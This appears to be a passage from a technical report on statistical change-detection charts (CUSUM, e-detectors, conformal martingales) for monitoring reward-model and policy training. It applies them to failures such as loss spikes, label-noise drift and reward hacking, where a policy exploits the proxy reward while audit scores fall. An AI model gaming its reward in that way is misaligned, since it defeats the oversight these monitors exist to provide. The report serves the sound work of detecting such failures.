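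Lee's delays for the CUSUM also match a pattern that VanBrackle and Reynolds reported in 1997. *Performance of Conventional X-bar Chart for Autocorrelated Data Using Smaller Sample Sizes* (Prajapati, 2013) summarizes their finding that positive correlation can speed up the detection of small shifts and slow down the detection of large ones. The faster detection is not a real gain, because a chart that raises a false alarm every 74 steps will often signal soon after a change by chance.

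Correlation does little harm to the Shewhart chart. *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts* (Mulder, Morris and Martin, 2003) found that the chart's average run length rises with correlation, because values beyond the limit arrive in clusters and only the first in each cluster matters. Keeping the run length at 370 with φ = 0.9 required lowering the limit from 3 standard deviations to 2.71. In independent data, that limit would give a false alarm about every 150 values.

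Correlation also makes each observation less informative. At φ = 0.5, each value carries a third as much information about a lasting shift as an independent value would. A developer can restore γ = 60,000 by raising h from 9.1 to about 26, but the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then grows from 19 steps to about 50.

### Correlation that a quick check misses

In a single pass over shuffled pairs, the noise from each batch is nearly independent of the rest. The losses are correlated because the weights fluctuate slightly, which changes the expected loss. Suppose these changes in expected loss have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a step-to-step correlation of 0.95 (both figures are invented), while the noise from eight pairs has a standard deviation of 0.21. The correlation between neighbouring losses is then only 0.05. But the long-run variance is again three times the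 ordinary variance, because the changes in expected loss contribute 39 times their own variance to it.

In *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation*, VanBrackle and Reynolds (1997) studied this kind of process, an autoregression with added independent noise, and found that correlation can significantly affect both EWMA and CUSUM charts. In a reward model run, this effect depends on how long the chart accumulates evidence. A spike detector that reacts within a few steps is hardly affected, but a chart tuned to a slow drift adds up values for long enough that the autoregression's wandering can trigger a false alarm.

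Larger batches make the correlation easier to see. With 256 pairs per step, the batch noise shrinks to 0.04 and losses at neighbouring steps correlate at about 0.6, because the wandering now makes up most of the variance.

In the policy phase, outputs within a batch are related too. Developers often sample several answers to each prompt, and a hard prompt lowers the quality of all of them. If a batch has eight answers to each of eight prompts, and answers to the same prompt correlate at 0.3, the variance of the batch average is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times what it would be with independent outputs. The average of the 64 outputs is then only as precise as the average of about 21 independent ones. We assumed independent outputs when estimating earlier that a chart could detect a shortcut within a few batches of 64, so those estimates are too optimistic by a factor of up to 3.1.

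### Smoothing in the logs

Dashboards usually smooth their curves, so a detector run on the smoothed values gets correlated data even when the raw values are independent. Neighbouring values of an eight-step moving average share seven of their eight inputs, and if the raw values are independent, the average's long-run variance is eight times its ordinary variance. Hugging Face's ten-step averages don't have this problem because they don't overlap.

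*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Two small agents learned to communicate in a simulated game, and after 20,000 episodes the researchers changed either the task's colours or its reward. A detector compared the latest ten returns (total rewards per episode) with a sample of slightly earlier ones. If the earlier sample also had ten values, the detector's threshold required every value in one sample to exceed every value in the other. Independent data would meet that condition about once in 92,000 tests.

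On raw returns, the detector averaged 0 alarms per run before the change in one scenario and 0.3 in the other, as this calculation would suggest. On an eight-episode moving average, it averaged about 300. Some of those alarms may reflect real learning, but the raw returns contained the same learning and set off almost none. The detector was hardly usable on raw returns either, since it missed the change in two of three runs in each scenario. Smoothing makes slow changes easier to see, but the threshold has to account for the smoothing.

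### Heavy tails and short baselines

Heavy tails hurt the Shewhart chart more than the CUSUM, the reverse of correlation. In the earlier example, a wrong label pushes the loss of one batch in 500 up by 5.6 standard errors. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 4.15 then raises a false alarm about every 500 steps instead of every 60,000. A CUSUM with h = 5 also signals at once, since the batch adds 5.1 to the sum, and its γ falls from 938 to about 330. With h = 9.1, the CUSUM signals only if ordinary noise adds the rest, which happens after roughly 4% of these batches. Its γ is then about 11,000, which is a fifth of the design value but far better than Shewhart's.

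A higher CUSUM threshold protects well against outliers only once it is larger than the outliers. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* reports more generally that the actual run length can be quite different from the nominal one when data are not normal.

All these effects are harder to correct when the baseline is short. At φ = 0.5, a baseline of 25 values estimates the mean only as precisely as about eight independent values would, so the typical error rises from 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, γ falls from 60,000 to about 390, even if the later data are independent. Lee found almost no loss when estimating σ from 10,000 observations (a run length of 73 instead of 74), but a whole reward model run may have only 3,000. Lee adds that the long-run variance can be substantially harder to estimate than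 the mean.

Positive correlation also makes σ look too small when it is estimated from the differences between successive losses, because neighbouring values are similar. Using these differences is a natural choice, since the trend hardly affects them. At φ = 0.5 the estimate is 29% too low, so a nominal limit of 3 standard deviations is actually 2.1, and a two-sided Shewhart chart raises a false alarm about every 30 values instead of every 370.

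### Feedback and replays

In the policy phase, each score changes the policy that produces the next outputs, whereas the readings on a factory control chart do not change the next item on the line. If the reward model overrates a phrase, the update makes the phrase more common, which earns more reward and strengthens the next update.

The CHERRL run that rewarded particular words fits this description closely. As the shortcut spread from 20% to 60% of outputs, the odds that an output used it grew by about 10% per step. When the share is low, this growth doubles it about every seven steps, and the evidence per output grows even faster.

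There is then no fixed post-change distribution f₁ and no constant information rate, so log γ / I is the wrong formula for the delay. Once a hack is spreading quickly, a stricter threshold adds even less delay than the formula predicts. But the formula doesn't describe the period when the shortcut is still rare. Feedback also changes the outputs of a healthy policy.

Rollbacks also create dependence. In the stretch of K2-Horizon where five of six replays spiked again, all the onsets fell within five steps of one another. At the overall rate of one episode per 2,500 steps, independent spikes would cluster this closely about once in five trillion cases. Repeated alarms after a rollback therefore count as one piece of evidence, but the usual false-alarm rate assumes that the chart restarts on fresh data.

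### Where the assumption nearly holds

New preference labels, compared with a frozen reference model in the order they were collected, come closest to being independent and identically distributed. If the team assigns prompts at random, their difficulty has no trend, and the reference model does not learn. Each agreement or disagreement between a label and the model is then nearly an independent draw with a fixed probability until the annotators change.

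The way annotators work can still make labels dependent. If labels arrive in blocks of 50 from one annotator at a time, and annotators' true agreement rates differ with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the long-run variance rises by about 60%. A chart designed for one false alarm per million labels then produces one in fewer than 50,000 labels. Mixing the annotators' work evenly through the stream removes most of the problem.

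Fresh audit samples are also close to i.i.d. if they come from one fixed checkpoint and use randomly drawn prompts. Samples from different checkpoints are still nearly independent but not identically distributed, because the policy has changed. If every audit uses the same prompts, the readings are also correlated.

### How well the theory fits each failure

For loss spikes, the theory reliably predicts detection delays but not false-alarm rates. A large jump stands out despite any plausible trend or correlation, whereas the false-alarm rate depends on the extreme tail of the loss distribution during healthy training, which developers seldom know well.

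Label-noise drift fits the theory best or worst depending on which data are monitored. The calculated thresholds and delays should be roughly right for labels taken in order of collection, but they are close to meaningless for the training loss. The drift worked out earlier raises the loss by 0.05, and in the trend example the loss falls by that much in about 240 steps. A healthy run that learns slightly more slowly than the control run would therefore look the same as a run with label-noise drift.

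For reward hacking, the theory fits the gap between proxy reward and audit score far better than it fits the proxy reward, because subtracting the audit score removes most of the trend seen in healthy training, and fresh audit samples are nearly independent. But the gap can still drift as a healthy policy improves, and a hack grows gradually. The detection delays calculated from the theory are useful for deciding how many outputs to audit, but the alarm threshold should come from the gaps seen in control runs.

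## Adapting the charts to trends and dependence

If the developer can predict a trend, the chart can monitor the residual, which is the observed value minus the prediction, divided by the standard deviation expected at that step. The main difficulty is making a prediction that follows healthy learning without also following a failure. Residuals can still be correlated, so the threshold needs a separate correction.

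### Subtracting a baseline

The simplest prediction is the median of recent losses, which the K2 Team used to score spikes. It needs no control run, but it adapts to failures as well as to normal changes in the loss. Suppose the healthy loss falls by 0.001 standard deviations per step, and a failure then raises it permanently by one standard deviation. As failed steps fill the window, the median rises and the residual shrinks. The table shows when a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 9.1 raises the alarm, ignoring noise.

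| Baseline | First residual after the failure | Steps to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the last 30 losses | 0.99 | never (the sum peaks at about 3.5) |
| Median of the last 100 | 0.95 | 31 |
| Median of the last 200 | 0.90 | 28 |
| Median of the last 600 | 0.70 | 61 |
| Median of 100 losses, ending 100 steps ago | 0.85 | 26 |

The K2 Team's window is 1% of the run, or 30 steps in a 3,000-step run. A baseline averaged over 30 steps works for detecting spikes, but it adjusts to a moderate lasting failure before the CUSUM can accumulate enough evidence. A 600-step baseline adjusts slowly, but its window is centred 300 steps back, when the healthy loss was 0.3 standard deviations higher, and this hides part of the rise caused by the failure. If the window ends 100 steps before the current step, the chart has 100 steps to detect the failure before the baseline starts to move.

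Subtracting a trailing median from the loss does not work for a slow failure, because the median follows the drift. If label noise raises the loss by 0.05 over 1,000 steps, and one step's loss has a standard deviation of 0.21, the drift is 0.00024 standard deviations per step. A 200-step median lags by about 100 steps, so the residual averages only 0.024 standard deviations, however long the drift continues.

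If the baseline is the median of several control runs at the same step, a failure in the current run can't shift it, because the control runs have already ended. But a healthy run may stay slightly above or below that baseline throughout. A developer can allow for this by raising k. If healthy runs differ from the baseline by up to 0.2 standard deviations, k = 0.7 keeps the average run length at 60,000 or more for all of them, but the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 19 steps to 29.

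Subtracting the loss of a control run on the same batches in the same order can also remove noise. If two reward models' losses on the same batch correlate at 0.8 (an invented figure), their difference has only 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 40% of the variance of a single loss. A rise of one standard deviation in one model's loss then provides 1.25 nats of evidence per step instead of 0.5. But wrong labels raise both losses, so the subtraction also removes most of the evidence of label-noise drift, which makes this design better suited to detecting optimizer or hardware failures.

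### Loss curves that collapse

A smaller model can sometimes supply the prediction. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes and subtracted from each loss curve the estimated irreducible loss L₀, which no amount of training would remove. They then rescaled each curve so that the length of the run and the final loss both equalled 1. The rescaled curves matched almost exactly, which is called collapse.

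A common formula for loss explains why. Suppose a model with N parameters has loss L₀ + T^−a + N^−b after T steps, leaving out constants. The best use of a fixed amount of computation balances the two terms so that aT^−a = bN^−b. With r = b/a, the rescaled loss at a fraction x of the run is

(r·x^−a + 1) / (r + 1),

which no longer depends on N. For example, if r = 1 and a = 0.5, every model's reducible loss halfway through the run is 1.21 times its final value. This formula describes runs with a constant learning rate, but Qiu and colleagues also found collapse with other schedules. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than the loss of a single model varied between random seeds. That precision requires dividing by the run's actual final loss, which a live monitor doesn't have.

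*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The models must share a learning rate schedule, a ratio of training tokens to parameters, and a normalized optimizer timescale, B/(ηλD), where B is the number of tokens per batch, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. The timescale is roughly the share of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. In *K2-Horizon*, four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters followed nearly the same normalized curve over 22 trillion tokens. Dividing by the final loss makes the curves meet at the end, but it doesn't make them agree earlier.

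To use collapse during a run, Bergsma and colleagues estimate the final loss by finding the divisor that best aligns the current curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. In one 1.8-billion-parameter run, the smoothed loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but the curve had begun to diverge from that of a 500-million-parameter run near 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. A numerical error in the loss computation, which appeared only at certain batch sizes per device, caused the divergence. After the team fixed the error and restarted from before the divergence, the run followed the reference closely.

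That is the best evidence that residuals can expose a failure hidden by a falling loss. But the 60% figure marks when the divergence began, and a chart with a known false-alarm rate would have taken more steps to signal it. Some deviations had other causes. Differences in learning rate warmup produced small early gaps, and in the longest runs the larger models' training loss fell below the shared curve while their held-out loss stayed on it.

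The alignment step can also hide a failure. If something raises the loss by 2% throughout the stretch used for alignment, the estimated final loss is also 2% too high and the residual is zero. Nobody appears to have tested whether reward models' loss curves collapse. Reward models start from pretrained language models and train on far less data, so a team would have to check for collapse on its own runs before relying on it.

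### Likelihood ratios that depend on the past

Charting residuals removes the trend but not the correlation. The most direct correction is to replace f₀(x) and f₁(x) in the CUSUM with the corresponding probabilities of each observation given all the earlier ones.

In the earlier autoregression with φ = 0.5, the new information in each value is x_t − 0.5x_{t−1}, which has a standard deviation of 0.87. When the mean rises by 1, the first of these differences also rises by 1, or 1.15 of its own standard deviations. Every later difference rises by only 0.5, or 0.58 standard deviations, because the previous value has risen too. At an average run length of 60,000, a CUSUM tuned to the later differences takes about 49 steps to raise an alarm. Raising the ordinary chart's threshold to allow for the correlation gave about the same delay. Modeling the correlation corrects the false-alarm rate but can't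 restore the information that the correlation has removed. It does help with a spike, because a jump of 12 standard deviations in the original series is nearly 14 of the difference's standard deviations when it first appears.

The first changed value needs a different likelihood ratio from the later ones, so the evidence depends on exactly when the change began. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that the CUSUM's recursion generally fails for dependent data. Lai solved this by recomputing the evidence for every start time within a limited window.

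Lai proved in 1998 that a CUSUM of this kind, without a window and with threshold log γ, is first-order optimal (optimal in the limit of large γ, as Lorden showed for independent data) under certain conditions. They concern the evidence accumulated over the n observations after a change:

- Divided by n, the evidence settles at a positive constant I.
- The evidence is very unlikely to run ahead of nI by more than a small percentage. This ensures that no rule can beat log γ / I.
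- The evidence is very unlikely to fall well short of nI, whenever the count starts after the change and whatever the data were before it. This ensures that the CUSUM achieves log γ / I.

Labels compared with a frozen reference should nearly meet these conditions after an abrupt rise in label noise, since each new label then provides about the same amount of evidence. The training loss meets them less well. If its standard deviation doubles during the run, a failure of the same size provides a quarter as much evidence per step at the end as at the start.

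Reward hacking violates the first condition in the opposite direction, because the evidence per step grows. For the related problem of testing one hypothesis against another, Tartakovsky and colleagues describe an extension in which the evidence may grow faster than in proportion to n. A simple ramp shows the effect. If the mean rises by s standard deviations per step, the total evidence after t steps is about s²t³/6, and it reaches log γ when

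t = (6 log γ / s²)^(1/3).

With s = 0.01 and γ = 60,000, detection takes 87 steps, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds only six. These figures assume the chart is designed for the ramp that actually occurs.

The third condition is harder to meet in the policy phase. If a shortcut doubles every seven steps, it takes about 23 steps to spread from 1% to 10% of outputs, but about 70 steps to reach 10% from 0.01%. The delay depends on what the policy learned before the change, so no single constant can cover every possible history.

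A more basic obstacle is that a developer has to estimate the healthy conditional distributions from a few control runs. If the estimate is wrong, the likelihood ratios may average more than 1 in healthy data, in which case the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

### Thresholds from resampled data

A developer can preserve the dependence in simulated healthy data instead of modelling it, and choose the threshold by experiment. The usual way to simulate the data is to cut the healthy series into blocks and join randomly chosen blocks into new series. Resampling single residuals doesn't work because it breaks up the streaks that cause false alarms.

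The blocks have to be longer than the correlation lasts. If the correlation halves with each step, it falls below 1% within seven steps. If it is multiplied by 0.95 instead, this takes 90 steps, and a 3,000-step control run provides only 33 separate blocks, too few to represent rare events.

Resampling can also understate how much a statistic varies. Wu and Apley found that a standard version of their refitting procedure substantially understated this variation, so they added a correction. Their method assumes independent observations, so even the corrected version would be unreliable for training losses.

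Setting the threshold from whole control runs avoids choosing a block length. The developer runs the chart on each control run, records its maximum, and uses the largest maximum as the threshold. If the new run is healthy and comes from the same recipe, its maximum is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking with the others. With R control runs, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/(R + 1), whatever the trend or correlation within a run. Limiting this chance to 5% requires 19 control runs, and with only three it can be as high as 25%.

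*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) applies a similar idea to a trained agent whose rewards might fall after deployment. In one of the test tasks, the agent controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps, rewards were correlated across hundreds of steps, and their variance changed during the episode. The method treats a whole episode as one observation, a vector of T rewards with covariance matrix Σ, rather than modeling the rewards as a time series. It assumes only that healthy episodes are independent and follow the same distribution.

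The test statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a vector of ones. Noisy or redundant steps get less weight. If the rewards are jointly normal and the failure lowers all of them equally, no other test with the same false-alarm probability detects the failure more often. For other distributions, the weighted sum is still at least as good as the plain average when there are many episodes. The gain is

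(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ1) / T²,

which is roughly the factor by which the test reduces the number of episodes needed. For two independent steps with variances of 1 and 9, it is (1 + 1/9) × 10 / 4 ≈ 2.8.

The method sets the threshold by drawing whole episodes at random from healthy reference data, joining them into a series, and repeating the sequential test on many such series. Greenberg reports that with this threshold, about 5% of healthy 50-episode series on HalfCheetah produced a false alarm, as intended. The new tests detected failures faster and more often than the plain average, a CUSUM and another standard test, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

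The agent's weights were frozen in these experiments, and the test needs many reference episodes. The main experiments used up to 10,000, although 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah. Treating each training run as an episode would therefore require hundreds of control runs. Labelling sessions are more like the episodes in these experiments. Suppose each annotator labels 200 pairs per session and usually tires toward the end. Agreement with a frozen reference then varies predictably within a session, and 300 healthy sessions require only 60,000 labels. A chart fitted to that pattern could detect when whole sessions get worse.

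### E-detectors

A newer approach requires neither a model of the dependence nor a collection of similar runs. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, replace the likelihood ratio with an e-process. This is a sequence of nonnegative numbers E₁, E₂, …, calculated from the data so far, whose average is at most 1 at every stopping time τ as long as the process is in control:

E[E_τ] ≤ 1.

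*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains an e-process through gambling. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the process is healthy. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim. A likelihood ratio is an example of such a fortune when there is one healthy distribution and one alternative. An e-process can test a set of healthy distributions at once, and the observations may be dependent.

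To detect a change at an unknown time, the e-detector starts a new bet at every observation. Let Λ_j(n) be the fortune at observation n from the bet that began at observation j. The Shiryaev-Roberts sum is

M_n = Λ₁(n) + Λ₂(n) + … + Λ_n(n),

and the alarm comes at the first time N when M_N ≥ A. If every bet multiplies its fortune by the same factor L_n at observation n, the update is M_n = L_n(M_{n−1} + 1), as in the classical chart.

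The average run length is at least A, and the proof takes a few lines. The data before observation j already determine whether the alarm has come earlier, that is, whether N ≥ j. Given those data, the bet that begins at j has an average fortune of at most 1 when the monitoring stops. Therefore

E[M_N] = Σ_j E[Λ_j(N); N ≥ j] ≤ Σ_j P(N ≥ j) = E[N],

where the semicolon means that the average counts only cases with N ≥ j. Since M_N is at least A at the alarm, E[N] ≥ E[M_N] ≥ A. If there is a positive chance that the alarm never comes, E[N] is infinite and the result holds anyway. The proof nowhere uses independence.

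Suppose an auditor checks a sample of the policy's outputs for errors that the reward model overlooks, and records x = 1 for an error and x = 0 otherwise. In a healthy run, the probability of an error is at most 0.05 given everything seen so far. Each bet multiplies its fortune by

1 + 2(x − 0.05),

which is 2.9 for an error and 0.9 for a clean output. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. If the true rate rises to 15%, the logarithm of the fortune grows by

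0.15 × log 2.9 + 0.85 × log 0.9 ≈ 0.070 nats per item.

A single bet reaches A = 10,000, or 9.21 nats, after about 130 audited items. The sum usually gets there sooner because it includes other bets.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives the general bet for values x between 0 and 1. The bet multiplies the fortune by 1 + c(x − θ), where θ is the healthy limit and c is the size of the bet. At c = 20 in this example, a single clean output would reduce the fortune to zero. The best c depends on the error rate after the change. For detecting a rise to 15%, it is 2.1, which gives exactly the ordinary likelihood ratio, so c = 2 detects the rise almost as quickly.

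| True error rate | Items to reach 10,000, bet of 2 | Items to reach 10,000, bet of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | never, except by chance | 1,140 |
| 10% | 790 | 520 |
| 15% | 130 | 220 |
| 30% | 37 | 81 |

The average of two e-detectors is also an e-detector. A monitor that averages these two needs at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats more evidence to raise an alarm than the better one alone, which takes about ten more items at an error rate of 15%.

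The average run length is still a poor guide to a single run, but Saha and Ramdas also show that the probability of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/A. The reason is that if monitoring stops at the alarm or at observation m, whichever comes first, the average of M at that time is at most m. M is at least A whenever there was an alarm, so A times the probability of an alarm is at most m. To keep the risk at or below 5% over 3,000 audited items, A has to be 60,000. The exponential approximation gave the same figure for independent data, but here it is a guarantee. At that threshold, a bet of 2 takes about 157 items to detect a rise to 15%.

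This threshold may be higher than necessary, as with the classical CUSUM. But when healthy data keep changing, Shin and colleagues see A as the only reasonable choice for both the CUSUM and the Shiryaev-Roberts sum. In that case they recommend the sum, which always reaches A no later than the largest single bet.

The guarantee does not require independence, but it does require the chance of an error to be at most 5% given the past results, which is stricter than an average of 5%. Suppose the auditor checks eight answers to each prompt in turn. After an error on a hard prompt, the chance of another might be 30%, so the guarantee fails even though the overall rate is 5%. To avoid this, the developer can audit one answer per prompt, or treat the share of errors among the eight answers as a single x. The limit also has to cover healthy changes in the policy. If the healthy error rate rises to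 7% at times, the limit must be at least 7%, and even the best bet then needs about 240 items to detect a rise to 15%.

The limit can follow a trend if the developer fixes each value before seeing the observation it applies to. A reward model in training misranks about half of its pairs at first and fewer later. If x is the share of misranked pairs in a batch, the limit on x might fall from 52% to 34% over the first 1,000 steps, staying slightly above the curve from the control runs. The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the expected value of x in a healthy run, given the past, is below the limit at every step.

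### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales need no limit or baseline, but they assume that healthy data are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if reordering the observations doesn't change their joint distribution (*Betting on Moments*, 2026). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent sequences.

If the data are exchangeable, each new observation is equally likely to rank anywhere among those seen so far. The method turns its rank into a p-value between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. The p-values from a healthy run are then independent and uniformly distributed, whatever the distribution of the data. A gambler bets against uniformity, for example by multiplying their fortune by 1.5 − p after each observation. This factor averages 1 if the p-values are uniform, and the fortune grows if many of them are small. Shin and colleagues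 show that these fortunes can serve as the e-processes in an e-detector.

A training sequence is a poor match because its order matters. In the earlier trend example, the loss falls by about one standard deviation over 1,000 steps. At the end of that stretch, a healthy loss is typically half a standard deviation below the median of the earlier losses, so it ranks in the lower half about 69% of the time. A gambler who bets on this gains about 0.075 nats per step and multiplies the starting money by 10,000 in roughly 120 steps. The method correctly detects that the data are not exchangeable, but the only cause is that the model is learning. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a related case, in which the test monitors scores produced by a model that keeps adapting during use.

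Exchangeable data don't guarantee quick detection either. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the method can have long delays, and proposes one that detects changes faster. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs drastic changes that leave the p-values uniform, even when the method ranks observations with full knowledge of the healthy distribution. A version that ranks new data against all past data also includes data from after the change in its comparisons, so it gradually treats the failure as normal.

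The method suits a stream of labels compared with a frozen reference, provided the team assigns prompts and annotators at random. It would then detect a change in the agreement rate without needing an estimate of the healthy rate.

### Deciding what healthy training looks like

Saha and Ramdas's detector assumes less than most methods. It raises an alarm only when no possible healthy distribution fits the data. But in their main examples, "healthy" means that the data keep the same unknown distribution throughout, which would not hold while a reward model is learning normally. Their version for dependent data lets each observation depend on the previous one, but the rule for that dependence has to stay fixed, and normal learning would change it too.

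Every method requires someone to define what normal change looks like. If a slow but healthy run and a failing run can produce the same losses, a chart of the loss cannot distinguish them. Each observation provides at most as much evidence as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the failure and the healthy behaviour most similar to it. A wider definition of healthy therefore slows detection, and there is no evidence against a failure that falls inside it. With a healthy limit of 7%, for example, an error rate that triples from 2% to 6% will raise an alarm only by chance.

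## Tests of standard charts on model data with known changes

Studies of other models provide the closest evidence on how the charts would perform in reward model training. In these studies, the researchers knew when the change happened and could score the alarms against it.

### Encoders that declined while their signals improved

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. The training used no labels and mainly rewarded the encoder for giving similar outputs for two versions of the same image. A simulator generated each image from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how well a linear model could recover these factors from the features. This measure, called readability, is an average R², so 1 means perfect recovery.

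In nine of ten runs at the default settings, readability rose, fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Across all 28 declining runs, median readability was 0.97 at the peak and 0.77 at the end. The training loss kept falling. Kakati tracked the loss and ten other signals that need no labels. On eight of these eleven signals, the declining runs looked better after the onset of the decline than runs without a decline. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have picked one at or after the onset in every declining run.

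Kakati then ran CUSUM, EWMA and Page-Hinkley charts on every signal and scored them on 26 declines and 13 healthy runs. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset. For each of the two network designs, Kakati set the threshold at 1.1 times the largest value the chart's statistic reached in four control runs. For the baseline, Kakati tried both the run's own early epochs and the control runs at the same epoch.

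The best combinations of signal and chart, picked after the results were known, each gave timely alarms in 9 of the 26 declines. Three signals reached that number.

| Signal | What it measures | Timely alarms (of 26) | Healthy runs with an alarm (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | how far the outputs are from a normal distribution | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ | how fast variance falls off across feature directions | 9 | 5 |
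| TwoNN | how many dimensions the features occupy | 9 | 6 or 7 |

Alarms based on the training loss were timely in only four declines. The count of nine is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kakati tried more than 150 combinations of signal, chart and baseline. Readings came every ten epochs, so the timely window held three readings, out of 28 in the longer runs and 13 in the shorter ones. A chart that raised one alarm per run at a random reading would have been timely in about three to six declines.

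### The same charts on a better signal

A variant of LiDAR that Kakati found by mistake did far better. LiDAR is a published quality score for encoders that sorts images into groups and measures how evenly the differences between groups spread over the feature directions. The images in a group normally share both shape and energy, but in Kakati's first evaluation they shared only energy, and each had a new shape. The groups then differed mainly in energy, so the score depended on how strongly the features represented energy, and that representation weakened during the decline.

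Detection depended far more on the choice of signal than on the choice of chart. With these groups and the control-run baseline, CUSUM and EWMA charts gave timely alarms in 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm in the 13 healthy runs. With ordinary groups, the same charts caught at most one decline.

This version of LiDAR was a useful alarm signal but a bad measure of encoder quality. It rose during the decline, although a higher LiDAR is supposed to mean a better encoder. The charts worked because they watched for changes in both directions. The signal also detected only some kinds of change. When Kakati added noise to the features of healthy runs, noise that obscured energy set off timely alarms in 12 to 14 of 21 runs, while noise that obscured shape set off none.

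Building this signal requires knowing the factors behind each image, which nobody knows for natural images. But a reward model's developer can write pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as a correct calculation and the same calculation with one wrong digit, and chart the average margin on those pairs. If Kakati's noise test is a guide, the chart would detect the model losing its ability to tell those answers apart but miss the loss of other abilities.

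A well-known problem in the policy phase is that a steady or rising reward can hide a decline in performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run whose exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while its training score stayed near 0.50, so a chart of the training score would have had no change to detect. Each held-out question provides 0.013 nats of evidence for a fall of that size, so a chart of the held-out answers would need about 1,070 questions to detect it at a false alarm rate of one per million.

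Kakati's study doesn't show how common such declines are, in reward models or elsewhere. The main encoder had 0.7 million parameters, all the images came from one simulator, and training on the same images with a different objective produced no declines.

As Kakati notes, the low counts for ordinary signals also don't show that detection is impossible. At most two readings in the timely window came at or after the onset. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 can signal within two readings only if the shift averages at least about three standard deviations. For a shift of one standard deviation, it needs about ten readings, or 100 epochs. The CUSUM and EWMA charts with the control-run baseline also used the change since the previous reading instead of the reading. A lasting jump in the signal then appears as a brief pulse, so a CUSUM has little to accumulate.

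The false-alarm rates are uncertain too. If the control runs and healthy runs were alike, setting the threshold at the largest of four control values would give a false alarm in at most 20% of healthy runs. But the control runs used images with a different distribution of shapes, and TwoNN raised alarms in about half of the healthy runs. Kakati says neither baseline has a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

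### The onset of hallucination

A better signal also mattered more than a better chart in a study of generated text. Itkin (2026) measured how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination and an alarm in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. The test data were 2,700 texts written by language models. Human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the texts contained at least one. For every token, the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the probability that the language model had given the token.

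Itkin estimated that these measurements provide 3.5 nats of evidence per hallucinated token. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per token, or an average run length of 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is log 100 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. A second estimation method gives 2.8 nats and a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens, but the real detectors were much slower than either minimum.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset, in tokens | Onsets caught |
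|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, limit on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

In summary, Itkin says that the recurrent network detects onsets in 11 to 13 tokens and that every detector catches under a third of them, but the boosted trees caught 40%. Replacing the linear classifier with boosted trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5.

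To explain the gap between the network and the floor, Itkin calculates how much of the evidence its score uses. Suppose a CUSUM adds up a score Y that is not the true log-likelihood ratio. Let ω be the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 in healthy data. The average run length at threshold h is then roughly e^(ωh), by the same reasoning as for a likelihood ratio. After the change, the sum gains E₁[Y] per token on average, so

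delay ≈ h / E₁[Y] ≈ log γ / (ω·E₁[Y]).

The product ω·E₁[Y] is the information rate that the score achieves, and Itkin proves that it can't exceed the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the recurrent network, the product is 0.95 × 0.82 ≈ 0.78 nats, about 22% of the estimated divergence of 3.5 nats. The predicted delay at this rate is 5.9 tokens. Recalibrating the network's confidence can't shorten it, because halving every Y doubles ω and leaves the product unchanged. Adding a measurement with an estimated 0.83 nats of new information didn't shorten the delay either, because the trained score didn't use it.

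A reward model monitor that compresses many metrics into one anomaly score could lose evidence in the same way. Its developer should estimate ω and E₁[Y] from the score's values in healthy and failed runs, instead of assuming that the score keeps all the information in the metrics. Itkin's numbers don't carry over, because they describe finished texts from fixed models and hallucinated passages averaging only about 11 tokens.

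### Delay measured only on caught changes

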